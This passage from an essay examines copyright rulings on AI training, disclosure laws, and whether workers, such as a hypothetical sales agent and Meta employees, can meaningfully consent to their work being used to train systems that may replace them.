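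Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Ross closed in early 2021, but the case continued. Judge Stephanos Bibas at first left fair use to a jury, then changed his mind and ruled in February 2025 that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair. Ross won the second and third factors, because headnotes are not very creative and the public never saw the copies, but lost the first and fourth. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI* explains that, on the fourth, Bibas found that Ross's use threatened both Westlaw and future sales of headnotes as training data.

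On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld his decision. It was the first US appeals court to rule on whether training an AI system is fair use, although Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped customers would treat it as a substitute, and some law firms had switched. The judges called Ross's use of Westlaw's content "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

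The judges also accepted the loss of licence fees as a harm. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes their finding that the market for headnotes as training text "is rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters did not have to show a sale to anyone else, and it was already training its own products on the headnotes. Mills overstates the finding by concluding that training is never fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging. The developing market was one consideration, and the judges were also dealing with a direct rival whose tool produced no writing of its own. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that they stressed this was not a generative AI case.

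In April 2026 the same court had favored the copier in a case about UpCodes, a website that republished technical standards word for word because building codes had made them law. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes that the court thought fair use was likely, partly because the body that wrote the standards had not proved that the site was taking its market. UpCodes was probably in the right even though it showed its users all the text it copied, which Ross, who was in the wrong, never did. What the copier was selling, and to whom, seems to have mattered more than whether customers saw the copied text.

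Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling on another ground, the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. A one-sentence statement of a legal rule may well be such a case.

The appeal dealt with a partial ruling, and no court has yet assessed damages. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, and that Ross's lawyers plan to ask the Supreme Court to take it.

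### Bartz and Kadrey

Ross built a tool for one market, but a model that generates text can compete with nearly anyone who writes. Two federal judges in California ruled on such models within two days of each other in June 2025.

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The company had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites and had also bought and scanned printed books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California ruled that training on the books was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". He ruled that scanning purchased books was also fair use, because the scan replaced the paper copy. He found that keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use, and ordered a trial on that part.

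The authors argued that Claude would lead to a mass of competing books, though they did not allege that its output copied theirs. Judge Alsup accepted that it might, but said this was not the kind of displacement "that concerns the Copyright Act", in a passage quoted in Fortune's *AI training is fair use, federal judge rules* (2025). He compared the authors' argument to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces more competing books. He also held that copyright did not entitle them to a market in training licences.

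In the second case, thirteen authors sued Meta, which had taken their books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria (2025), in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, agreed with Alsup that such training is highly transformative, and he too ruled for the developer. He rejected the authors' claim to lost licence fees as circular. He also rejected their complaint that Llama could reproduce passages from their books, because it had produced no more than about 50 words from them in tests.

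But Chhabria thought that dilution could count, and that it would often decide such cases in the authors' favour. The authors in this case had barely mentioned it and offered no meaningful evidence of it. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) quotes him as writing that his ruling meant only that they "made the wrong arguments". He thought machine-written novels might not dent a famous author's sales, but feared that they could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed", as quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case*.

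The two judges differ over what the fourth factor, which the statute words as "the effect of the use", measures. Chhabria considers the use to be the copying that goes into training, so any sales that the authors lose because of it are an effect, even if every machine-written book is entirely original. Alsup treats sales lost to original books as ordinary competition, however those books were produced.

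Both readings have drawbacks. Under Alsup's, a developer that stops its model from repeating its training texts faces very little risk under the fourth factor, even if writers' incomes fall. Chhabria's lets a novelist object to competition in a genre she does not own. It also makes causation hard to show, because removing one novel from the training data would probably leave the model and the number of competing books much the same. A court can avoid this problem by asking what happens when developers copy books in general, as the fourth factor allows. But that treats the loss as one authors suffer as a group, while each of them has to sue over her own book.

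### What Anthropic paid for

Anthropic settled in August 2025, before the trial over the pirated books, for about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,100 for each book covered. It also had to destroy the pirated files. Mills reports that the court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC* says that the settlement resolves only past liability for pirated works, though people easily mistake the large sum for the price of training on books. The settlement gives Anthropic no licence for future training, and authors can still sue over anything Claude writes that copies them. It also doesn't settle any point of law. No appeal court reviewed Alsup's view that the training was fair use, and other judges need not follow it.

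The $1.5 billion settlement pays about $3,100 per book for about 480,000 books. If Anthropic had bought a copy of each for $20, it would have spent less than $10 million, and on Alsup's reasoning it could then have scanned and trained on all of them without owing the authors anything more. The settlement therefore compensates authors for how the company got their books, and pays them nothing for readers they lose to machine-written novels.

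### The argument in New York

The next important ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is handling the combined copyright cases against OpenAI. Publishers in those cases are suing over 10.8 million works. OpenAI has asked for judgment without a trial and has quoted 20 outside briefs in its support, including one from the United States government (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Stein had not ruled by early November 2026.

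Several of those briefs attack the theory of market dilution. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, calls dilution a speculative, collective harm that individual rights are poorly suited to address. That is a fair criticism of a remedy that would pay each author as though her own book had caused the dilution, but it is a less persuasive reason to ignore the harm. Sag accepts that some indirect substitution might count in the right circumstances.

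On lost fees, Sag argues that owners cannot claim a market for transformative uses, that existing deals are often made to get access to material or end litigation, and that nobody could license text on the scale of the internet. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, replies in its own brief that robust markets for training licences already exist and that the California rulings do not help OpenAI. The two sides may partly be describing different material, since a newspaper group can license its whole archive in one contract, but nobody could negotiate with everyone who has ever posted on a forum.

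EU law lets anyone copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out, so judges there do not weigh the four factors used in US fair-use cases. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and could reproduce them in response to simple requests. The court held that the exception covers copying a work to analyse it but not storing the work inside a model, which damages the owner's ability to earn from it. This was a first-instance ruling and was open to appeal when issued. Because it concerns copies that can replace the original, it does little for a songwriter whose lyrics a model has learned from but cannot reproduce.

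### The people who wrote the headnotes

Thomson Reuters could sue Ross because it owned the headnotes, but the editors who wrote them had no right to sue. Under the American *work made for hire* rule, an employer counts as the author of whatever its staff write as part of their jobs. British law also makes the employer the first owner unless the contract provides otherwise. German law treats the employee as the author but normally gives the employer the rights it needs to use the work. Freelancers in the United States usually keep their copyright until they sign it away, but clients often insist that they sign.

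Thomson Reuters had itself trained an AI search function, WestSearch Plus, on the headnotes. Its editors had no copyright ground for objecting, and they would have had none if the company had instead built a system to write headnotes and then dismissed the editors. The Third Circuit protected the company against a rival that had exploited the editors' judgment, and if a market for headnotes as training data develops, the company will collect the fees. Copyright can even speed up employees' replacement by giving their employer something to sell to a developer.

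Owning the copyright in their work would protect only part of what makes a worker replaceable, because copyright does not cover methods or style. The Supreme Court held in 1879 that the copyright in a book explaining a bookkeeping system did not stop others from using the system. A skill file that lists the steps a colleague takes when reviewing a program is in much the same position, unless it copies long stretches of the colleague's wording. Likewise, if an author makes dry, short-sentenced crime novels popular, a model that writes in that style takes nothing that copyright protects.

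Ruth has no copyright claim against her employer. The company probably owns whatever copyright exists in the recordings of her calls, and the supplier mostly took her method from them, such as when to mention the price and what to tell a customer who thinks the contract is too long. If a competing broadband company had copied the recordings to build the same system, her employer might have sued it, but Ruth would have had no share in any damages.

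### The apprentice argument

People who defend unlicensed training often say that machines are only doing what human learners have always done. Alsup's order in the Northern District of California compares Anthropic's models with "any reader aspiring to be a writer". Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A person may learn from other people's work without asking them.
2. Having learned, that person may compete with them, provided that they do not copy protected expression.
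3. Training a model on a work is like a person learning from it, in every respect that matters here.
4. A developer may therefore train a model on other people's work and sell its services in competition with them.

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise. A cook who has worked in a good restaurant may open another across the street. The first premise needs a qualification, because the law allows learning but may not allow copying in order to learn. Texaco's researchers were people reading scientific articles, and the company still lost because of the photocopies. If Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes into a manual for new staff, it would probably have infringed as well. The result in Ross's case is therefore consistent with treating people and machines alike.

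Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Some object that a developer copies every word, whereas a reader makes no copy. Defenders reply that nobody reads these copies, and that courts have allowed such copying before, as when Google scanned millions of books to make them searchable. Copyright Alliance considers such cases different. It has a point, because a search engine for books helps readers find them, while a text generator may give readers a reason not to look. Ross also tried to rely on the fact that its copying was hidden, but the Third Circuit replied that training was just a step towards a competing service.

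A model also differs from an apprentice in scale, because an apprentice becomes one more competitor while a model can serve millions of customers at once. Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren for this reason, and Ballard Spahr (2025) identifies his rejection of it as one of the main differences between the two rulings. A child who learns to write well will produce her own books, whereas a single person with a model can produce any number of them with very little effort. Defenders answer that the law has never capped how far a competitor may succeed, and that factories legally put whole trades out of work. Some of the early machines also embodied what craftsmen knew. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks displacement is unlawful in itself, but it does not show that people would have accepted the second premise so readily if every apprentice had been able to take all of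 the master's customers.

Copying someone's work does more harm when the competing system can be built quickly. A human learner needs years to become a serious competitor, and in that time the established worker keeps earning and can move into something else. The usual reply is that copyright has never guaranteed anyone a head start in a style or method, and that employment law should soften a sudden loss of income. This seems right about copyright, but it concedes that there is a loss for some other body of law to address.

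The argument establishes that learning from honestly obtained published work is not wrong in itself, and a developer who buys its books can fairly rely on that. It gives much less support to a developer who takes material from a particular business to win that business's customers, as Ross did.

The word "apprentice" is also an odd choice. Apprentices in early modern Europe commonly worked a fixed number of years for little or no pay, and their families often paid the master a fee. Many guilds limited how many apprentices a master could take. The master agreed to train a future competitor and got something in return. Someone who reads a library book has made no such agreement with its author, so the argument would be better named after readers. It also suits published books much better than workplace records. Ruth's calls with her customers were private and unpublished. When she corrected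 the new system's drafts, much as a master corrects a beginner's work, nobody had told her that she was training a successor.

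## What a contributor must be told

Ruth's manager told her that she was helping to test an assistant. That was true, but it left out what she would most have wanted to know. Whether the company wronged her depends on what it owed her, which is separate from what it owed its customers or the authorities.

### Four audiences

Disclosure about training data can serve four groups of people:

- A contributor *before* the recording, or before a new use of an old one, has a decision to make and needs to know what the system is for and how it may affect them.
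- A contributor *afterwards* needs to know whether a developer used their recordings, so that they can object or bring a claim.
- The public needs a general account of where the data came from, mainly to choose between products and judge the companies that make them.
- Regulators need detailed records, and can often see trade secrets that a company would never publish.

Telling one group seldom helps another. Suppose Ruth's company had announced on its website that it built its sales system from "recorded customer calls". Customers would have learned something, but Ruth still would not have known whether any of the calls were hers, and the announcement would have come after the system was finished. A letter to Ruth beforehand would have helped her without informing customers. A regulator with a list of all 1,000 recordings would not normally write to the people in them.

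### The materiality argument

A fact is *material* to a decision if a reasonable person would give it weight, either in deciding whether to agree or in deciding what to ask for in return. The case against Ruth's employer can then run as follows:

1. People consent to a use of their recordings only if they know the material facts about it.
2. The prospect that the recordings will help to replace them is a material fact.
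3. The collector knows of that prospect or intends it.
4. A collector who hides it therefore does not have their consent.

Before surgery, a patient must be told the material facts, which include the main risks but not every stitch. Ordinary commerce requires less disclosure. In the 1960s Walt Disney's company bought land in Florida through companies with unfamiliar names so that the owners would not raise their prices. The buyer's identity was plainly material, yet the sales stood. Anyone who argues that contributors must be told the material facts therefore needs a reason to treat recordings more like surgery than like land sales.

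There is a fairly good argument for requiring disclosure to employees. An employer directs the work and relies on the worker's good faith, and the recordings can be used to compete with the worker, whereas the land in Florida did not compete with the people who sold it. The argument is weaker for a freelancer who sells a single recording to a stranger. The buyer's silence may be lawful in that case, but a false assurance like the one Lovo allegedly gave its actors may not be.

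The best evidence so far on whether replacement is material is indirect. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study from June and July 2026 in which 61 full-time professionals in management, sales, human resources and marketing worked through a simulated task from their own field, such as negotiating a discount with a customer. Software then condensed their answers, reasoning and conversations into reusable knowledge. The researchers asked a random half of them to let human professionals reuse this knowledge, and the other half to let AI systems reuse it.

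Thirty of the 31 people in the human group agreed (96.8 per cent), compared with 23 of the 30 in the AI group (76.7 per cent). Results were broadly similar for a second decision, about adding the material to a real public repository. In their written answers, five people in the AI group mentioned a fear of being replaced, compared with one in the human group. One of the five worried about a future in which "you have trained AI to replace your functions".

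The experiment is small, and if one fewer person had refused in the AI group, the difference would have just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Nobody's real job was at stake, and the researchers varied who would reuse the knowledge without warning anyone about replacement. People may also have refused because they doubted that an AI system could handle a delicate situation, a concern several of them mentioned. Song and colleagues cite a related field experiment by Cullen and colleagues on how career incentives affect what workers supply for AI training. But no experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have warned some workers that their data might be used to replace them and compared their decisions with those of workers who got no warning.

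A fact can be material even if it doesn't change whether people agree, because it may change the terms they want. Three-quarters of the AI group still agreed, and an employer could argue from this that the fact matters to only a minority. But participants in both groups said on average that protection against being replaced would make them more willing to contribute. An employer's reason for silence also tends to support treating the fact as material, since managers who keep quiet because they expect staff to leave or stop cooperating already believe that the information would change what people do.

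An employer's reasons for delaying an announcement are a poor justification for asking people to help with the plan in the meantime, as Ruth's company did when it had her correct the drafts. The delay itself may be justified, since employers can fairly say that they keep many plans from staff, including mergers and office closures, and that early rumours do harm.

A collector often does not know, when it records people's work, that the recordings will be used to train their replacement. A company that began recording calls eight years ago to check their quality could not have warned anyone about a system that nobody had yet built. Commonwealth Bank may have been just as unable to warn Kathryn Sullivan. A collector can hide only what it knows, so the argument from concealment, as it stands, fails in such cases.

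The duty to inform contributors can apply when a company decides to train a system on old recordings, because that decision is a definite event and the company can tell people before it hands anything over. Tracing former staff costs money, but a company that needs 1,000 calls can leave out those of anyone it cannot reach. A developer that scrapes text from millions of websites cannot do this, so the later duty works mainly for workplaces and commissioned recordings.

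A duty to disclose that depends on actual knowledge also rewards companies for delaying decisions about staffing, because managers could build the system first and discuss jobs only once it works. A better standard is what a reasonable company would foresee. If the supplier's pitch or the internal budget counts savings on wages, the company has foreseen that the system may replace people.

If a company hides from workers that their recordings will train their replacements, and the workers do not know this from elsewhere, they have not consented. The company then cannot claim that they agreed, but it has not necessarily broken the law, since it may have other grounds for using the recordings.

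### Mixed uses, vague purposes and unread notices

Ruth's manager could defend the word "assistant", because the same recordings can help staff and replace them, sometimes in one product. The support tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied helped staff but also made it possible to employ fewer of them. An honest notice for such a tool would mention both effects. Every employer might then add "this may affect your role" to every form, which would soon make the phrase meaningless. A useful warning has to distinguish a plan to replace staff from a possibility, and identify the tasks involved.

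A notice that gives its purpose as "research" or "improving our products" does not tell contributors whether their outputs will train their replacement. Research can lead to a product, and an improvement could be anything from a corrected spelling to a system that does the contributor's whole job. Companies understandably prefer such broad phrases because they do not want to ask for consent again each time a project changes. But contributors who have read the notice should be able to name the kind of system their outputs will train and the people whose work it will do.

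Many people will not read even a good notice, particularly if it arrives among the forms on their first day at work. That makes the notice weaker evidence of consent, but it is still useful because one union representative or journalist who reads it can tell everybody else. Timing and format help too. People are less likely to overlook a page describing their own sales technique than a clause about product improvement. Song and colleagues showed each participant a preview of the knowledge the software had extracted, let them correct or delete parts of it, and only then asked for permission, separately for each type of material.

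### What the new disclosure laws require

Several recent laws require companies to disclose information about AI and the people whose work it uses or whose jobs it replaces, but none of the four below requires companies to notify individual contributors.

| Law | Who gets the information | When | What it reveals about contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: training summary | The public | When a model goes on the market | Main datasets and most-scraped websites |
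| California AB 2013 | The public | Before a system's release | Sources or owners of datasets, and whether they include personal information |
| New York: synthetic performers | People who see the advertisement | When the advertisement appears | Nothing |
| Connecticut: layoff notices | The state Labor Department | When an employer gives notice of layoffs | Nothing |

Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the European Union market has had to publish a summary of what it trained the model on. Companies have until August 2027 to do the same for older models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

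The public summary described in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including alignment, which shapes how a model behaves. Large developers must list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content, but need not list individual works. A travel blogger might therefore find the site that hosts her blog listed without learning whether the developer used her posts. The AI Office checks that the form is properly completed but does not check for particular works.

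Developers can give less detail about licensed data, because the rightsholders who signed the licences already know about them. But employees don't sign these licences, so Ruth would not know if her company licensed her calls to a developer. Developers also need not report material that a model only uses while running, unless the model learns from it, so a playbook or a skill file could stay out of the summary.

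The Commission states that the summary does not replace the information that companies must give individuals under data-protection law.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries in January 2026, plus a similar document from Microsoft. It found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although enforcement was still nearly seven months away. The image company Bria, which reported using only licensed data, scored 95 per cent for usefulness, partly because the form requires so little information about such data. A developer can evidently complete the form very well while telling the people behind its data almost nothing.

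California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems that developers offer to the public, including those released since 2022. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists twelve topics for a summary on the developer's website, including who owns the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information. It does not expressly require a searchable list of works, as Popular AI notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources such as public material, users and human trainers, so a person who once rated answers for the company could confirm from it only that raters contributed.

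xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, argues that the law unconstitutionally forces it to speak and to give up trade secrets. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. No court has finally decided whether the law is constitutional, and it remains in force.

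The state's defence shows that the law is meant to serve consumers. California's attorney general told the appeals court that the information will "help consumers decide if they will use a generative AI model", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state has a legal reason to emphasise consumers, because American courts apply a less demanding free-speech test to factual information about products.

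xAI's worry about secrets has some force against publication, because even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. It has much less force against private notice. A letter telling 30 sales staff that their calls will train a sales system would reveal little to a competitor.

Since 9 June 2026, advertisers in New York have had to disclose conspicuously when they knowingly use a synthetic performer, meaning an AI-generated performer not recognisable as any specific real person. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) sets penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Advertisers do not have to tell viewers, or the actors themselves, whose filmed performances were used to create the synthetic performer. Audio advertisements are exempt, so the law does not help voice actors. McDermott's *New York's synthetic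 performer disclosure law* notes that the law also gives nobody an express right to sue, which probably leaves enforcement to the state.

American federal law requires larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs. Section 26 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) requires employers who file such a notice with the state's Labor Department to disclose whether the layoffs "are related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change". The rule took effect on 1 October 2026.

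This could eventually produce better figures on how many jobs AI displaces, although they will be imprecise because a single question also covers other technology. It does little for consent, because employers send the answer to the department after the system has learned the job, and they do not have to report whose work trained it. Small layoffs, like the 18 jobs cut at Ruth's company, are also left out, since the federal duty generally begins when at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs.

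Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a system used for important decisions about them, as Vivek (2026) explains in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*. A rejected applicant can ask about the system and its inputs, but the workers whose past decisions trained it get no notice.

Contributors who want to find out afterwards whether their work was used for training often have to sue, and even that may not be enough. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that at a hearing in September 2026 the judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me".

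The rules that apply to contributors mostly come from other areas of law and from union contracts. European data-protection law requires companies to tell people how they use their personal data, and some union contracts require notice to the union. California's AB 2602 has a similar effect for some performers whose contracts cover digital replicas.

### Two notices for Ruth

Ruth's company could have put a notice like this in the staff handbook:

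> We record calls for training and quality purposes. We may also use recordings for research and to improve our products and services.

Every word would have been true, and Ruth would have had no reason to think about her job. An adequate notice would have reached her by letter before the company gave the recordings to its supplier:

> On 1 March we plan to give our supplier 1,000 recorded sales calls, including 35 of yours. The supplier will use the best ones to write a playbook for an AI system that sells broadband by phone. The system will not use your voice. In March and April we will also ask you to correct the system's draft answers, and the supplier will use your corrections to improve the system. The system will do some of the work your team does now. If it sells well, we expect to need fewer people. We have not decided how many, and will tell you as soon as we have. If you want us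 to leave out your calls, or do not want to correct the drafts, you have until 15 February to tell us. We will not hold it against you. The project will go ahead without you, so refusing may not protect your job. By 30 April we will tell you which of your calls the supplier used. We will ask you again before using them for anything else.

The second notice refers to a specific number of Ruth's own calls instead of "recordings", so that she knows the request concerns her. It describes a system that sells broadband, as she does, instead of using the handbook's phrase "products and services". The sentence about her voice rules out a use she might otherwise fear. The company asks separately for her corrections because, unlike the calls, they are new work that she can still decline to do.

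The paragraph about staffing contains the material fact. In it, the company addresses the subject despite its uncertainty, without claiming to be more certain than it is. If the company had already settled on a team of 12, "we have not decided how many" would be a lie, and the notice would be worse than the vague one.

The last paragraph helps Ruth after she has contributed. She would learn from the company, rather than from a former colleague, that 12 of her calls went into the playbook. Because the company promises to ask again, her permission also covers only this project.

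Although the company could easily write the offer to leave out Ruth's calls, she would find it the hardest part of the disclosure to rely on, because she has to give her answer to the people who will later choose which 12 of the 30 staff to keep.

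## Whether an employee can freely consent

Even the honest notice would have left Ruth with an awkward choice. Consent has to be voluntary as well as informed, and a worker who knows exactly what a recording is for may still be unable to refuse it. Whether consent is voluntary depends mostly on what happens to workers who refuse.

### Threats and offers

In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested telling threats from offers by comparing how someone would fare if they refused a proposal with how they would have fared if nobody had made it. The proposal is a threat if refusing leaves them worse off, and an offer if refusing leaves them where they were and accepting would improve their position. A robber who demands "your money or your life" is making a threat, because his victim would otherwise have kept both, while a neighbour who will pay £50 for an old bicycle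 is making an offer.

Recording at work can be either, depending on who is asked and what refusing costs them:

| Person asked to accept recording | Position if nobody had asked | Position after refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant for a new job | No job there | No job there | Offer |
| Employee, on pain of dismissal | Job, without recording | No job | Threat |
| Employee, in return for a bonus | Job, no bonus | Job, no bonus | Offer |
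| Employee whose answer affects promotion | Job, usual prospects | Job, worse prospects | Threat |

Making recording a condition of employment is an offer to an applicant, but a threat to an employee who has done the same job unrecorded for years.

An American employer might dispute the second row. Most private employers there can dismiss staff at any time for almost any reason, so the employer could say that it never owed anyone a job without recording and is now offering to continue the job on new terms. But the test depends on what would have happened without the proposal, and in most cases the employee would have kept working. A proposal can also be a threat even if the employer has a legal right to carry it out, just as blackmail involves a threat even when the blackmailer could legally publish the secret.

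Nozick saw that it is sometimes wrong to judge a proposal against what would normally happen. In his example, an owner beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for some service. This proposal is an offer compared with the slave's usual day, but a threat compared with what anyone is owed. People who think workers have a right not to train their own replacement will therefore see a threat even in the applicant's case.

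Planned layoffs complicate the comparison further, because when the number of jobs is fixed, rewarding the people who agree penalises everyone else. Ruth's company kept 12 people out of 30, so each would have had a 40 per cent chance of staying if it had chosen at random. If it had instead promised to keep anyone who helped to correct the drafts, and exactly 12 people had volunteered, the other 18 would have had no chance of staying.

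### Void, ordinary or conditional

Some people hold that an employee's consent to such recording is void. Most workers need their wages and may take months to find another job, and changing jobs doesn't help if every employer in the trade records its staff. Workers also feel pressure from a manager who controls pay, promotion and layoffs, even if the manager never mentions them. On this view, a signature shows only that the worker wanted to stay employed. Employees' consent is suspect under European data-protection law for much the same reason.

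If needing wages makes an employee's consent to recording void, it should also void their consent to the salary and the night shifts, because that need affects every term of a job. People who think the consent is void can reply that the law already stops workers from signing away a few things, such as the minimum wage and basic safety, and that recordings used to replace people belong on that list. They can argue that most terms of employment end with the job, whereas a recording can go on doing the work after the person has left. But a ban would also apply to people who are glad to agree, as Vannessa Sloan apparently was when she let ScotRail use her voice.

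The opposite view is that recording is an ordinary term of employment. Employers pay for the work, own most of what it produces and decide how staff do it. They have always tried to learn from their best people, by writing manuals or having trainees sit beside them, and staff have no veto over this. Staff who dislike the new term can leave, and applicants who know about it can ask for higher pay. This argument is reasonable for new recruits, but it is harder to defend when the employer adds the term years later and gives nothing in return, because the existing salary was agreed without it.

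A third view, between these two, is that consent counts if the worker can refuse without penalty. A penalty here means any loss the worker would not have suffered if nobody had asked, such as dismissal, a worse review or a place on the layoff list. This view seems the best of the three because it lets willing workers agree and protects the rest. Its weakness is that penalties are hard to prove, since managers seldom write down why someone missed a promotion. An employer can reduce this problem by having someone other than the managers who decide on pay and layoffs collect the answers, and by never telling those managers who refused.

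Even a penalty-free refusal would have done little to save Ruth's job, since the supplier could have replaced her 12 calls with a colleague's.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

The largest known dispute of this kind took place at Meta. Roytburg (2026) reported on 21 April, in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, that the company was installing software on its American employees' work computers. The software, which Meta called the Model Capability Initiative, recorded mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a designated list of apps and websites.

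According to internal material described in TNW's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*, the tracking covered more than 200 apps and sites, and the software could capture emails, chat messages, browsing history and changes to code. When staff raised the inclusion of Gmail, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied that it might be best not to check personal email on a work computer, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

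Meta said it needed real examples of simple things people do on computers, such as choosing from dropdown menus, because its models were poor at them. Staff could help just by doing their normal work. The company promised safeguards for sensitive content and said it would not use the data for performance reviews or anything else besides training the models. Bosworth's memo also described a larger aim, in which agents would "primarily do the work" and employees would supervise and correct them.

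Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave another reason for recording employees in particular. He told a staff meeting that AI "learns from watching really smart people do things" and that the company's engineers made better subjects than outside contractors, according to a leaked recording described in eWeek's *Leaked Audio Reveals Why Meta Tracked Employees Before Layoffs*.

Employees could not refuse. Bosworth told one who asked, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." That same week, Meta confirmed it would lay off about 8,000 people, 10 per cent of its workforce, and leave 6,000 vacancies unfilled.

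Many staff feared they were helping to automate their own jobs. Meta did not say it would use the recordings to replace them, and the timing of the layoffs is weak evidence that it had already done so. The company was preparing cuts when it announced the programme, and a few weeks of recorded clicks could hardly have produced a system able to do 8,000 jobs. The fear is more plausible for later cuts. Bosworth had described agents doing most of the work, and TNW's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) reported that Meta planned further reductions in the second half of the year.

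Some staff also worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and others complained that the software drained their batteries. An engineer wrote in a post, which nearly 20,000 colleagues saw and Futurism quoted, that screen recording felt like an invasion of privacy. The engineer also objected more broadly to a world in which people are "exploited for their training data".

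On 12 May, eight days before the layoffs, flyers appeared in several American offices calling the programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory". They directed staff to a petition and cited the National Labor Relations Act, the federal law that protects workers who organise over working conditions. The *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* called the collection coercive and non-consensual and demanded that the company stop it for employees, contractors and interns. It also alleged that executives could opt out but other staff could not.

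More than 1,800 people eventually signed, about 2 per cent of the 78,865 people Meta employed before the cuts. That most staff did not sign is poor evidence that they agreed, because signing meant putting their names and job titles on a public protest against their employer while it was deciding whom to dismiss.

In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also request a full exemption, but in the memo announcing these options, Meta did not explain who would get one. A pause might keep a tax return out of the data, but it did not help employees who objected to training the agents at all.

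Meta suspended the programme while it investigated a security problem that an engineer reported on 22 June: anyone in the company could read data the software had collected. The exposed data included transcriptions, private conversations and performance information, according to Quartz (2026), and one employee said that it also included personal tax and medical records. Meta said that it had no indication that staff had improperly accessed anything. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reported that Bosworth acknowledged to employees that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review. He later explained that a researcher had put a transformed version of the data where it was not supposed to go.

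At about the same time, Meta reversed another compulsory measure, a transfer staff called "the draft" that had moved roughly 6,500 people into AI training roles six weeks earlier. The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026) quotes a memo in which the company promised to "defer to each individual's choice".

As of mid-September, the Model Capability Initiative was suspended but not cancelled. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta indicated participation would be optional if the programme returned. Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained any models on it.

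Meta told its employees about the recording and started it without asking for their consent, so it would be slightly wrong to say that they consented under pressure. Employees could be sure of avoiding it only by leaving the company or, as Platformer noted, by moving to Europe, where Meta did not run the programme. Defenders of the ordinary-term view could say that staff accepted the recording by continuing to work, and that Meta's engineers could find other jobs more easily than most people. But these employees had taken their jobs before recording was a condition, so by Nozick's test they faced a threat. Meta's promise about performance reviews would not have been enough to make refusal safe, because it covered what the recordings contained and not requests for an exemption, which showed the company who objected.

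### Skill files and departing colleagues

One colleague can make a skill file in an afternoon from existing messages, whereas a keystroke programme needs the employer's software on every employee's computer. *colleague.skill*, the program that Zhou, Liu and colleagues describe, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2026. According to the account reposted by Global Neighbours, Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, built it in four hours. It had the slogan "Turn cold farewells into warm Skills" and came with presets for the styles of particular companies, such as "ByteDance style".

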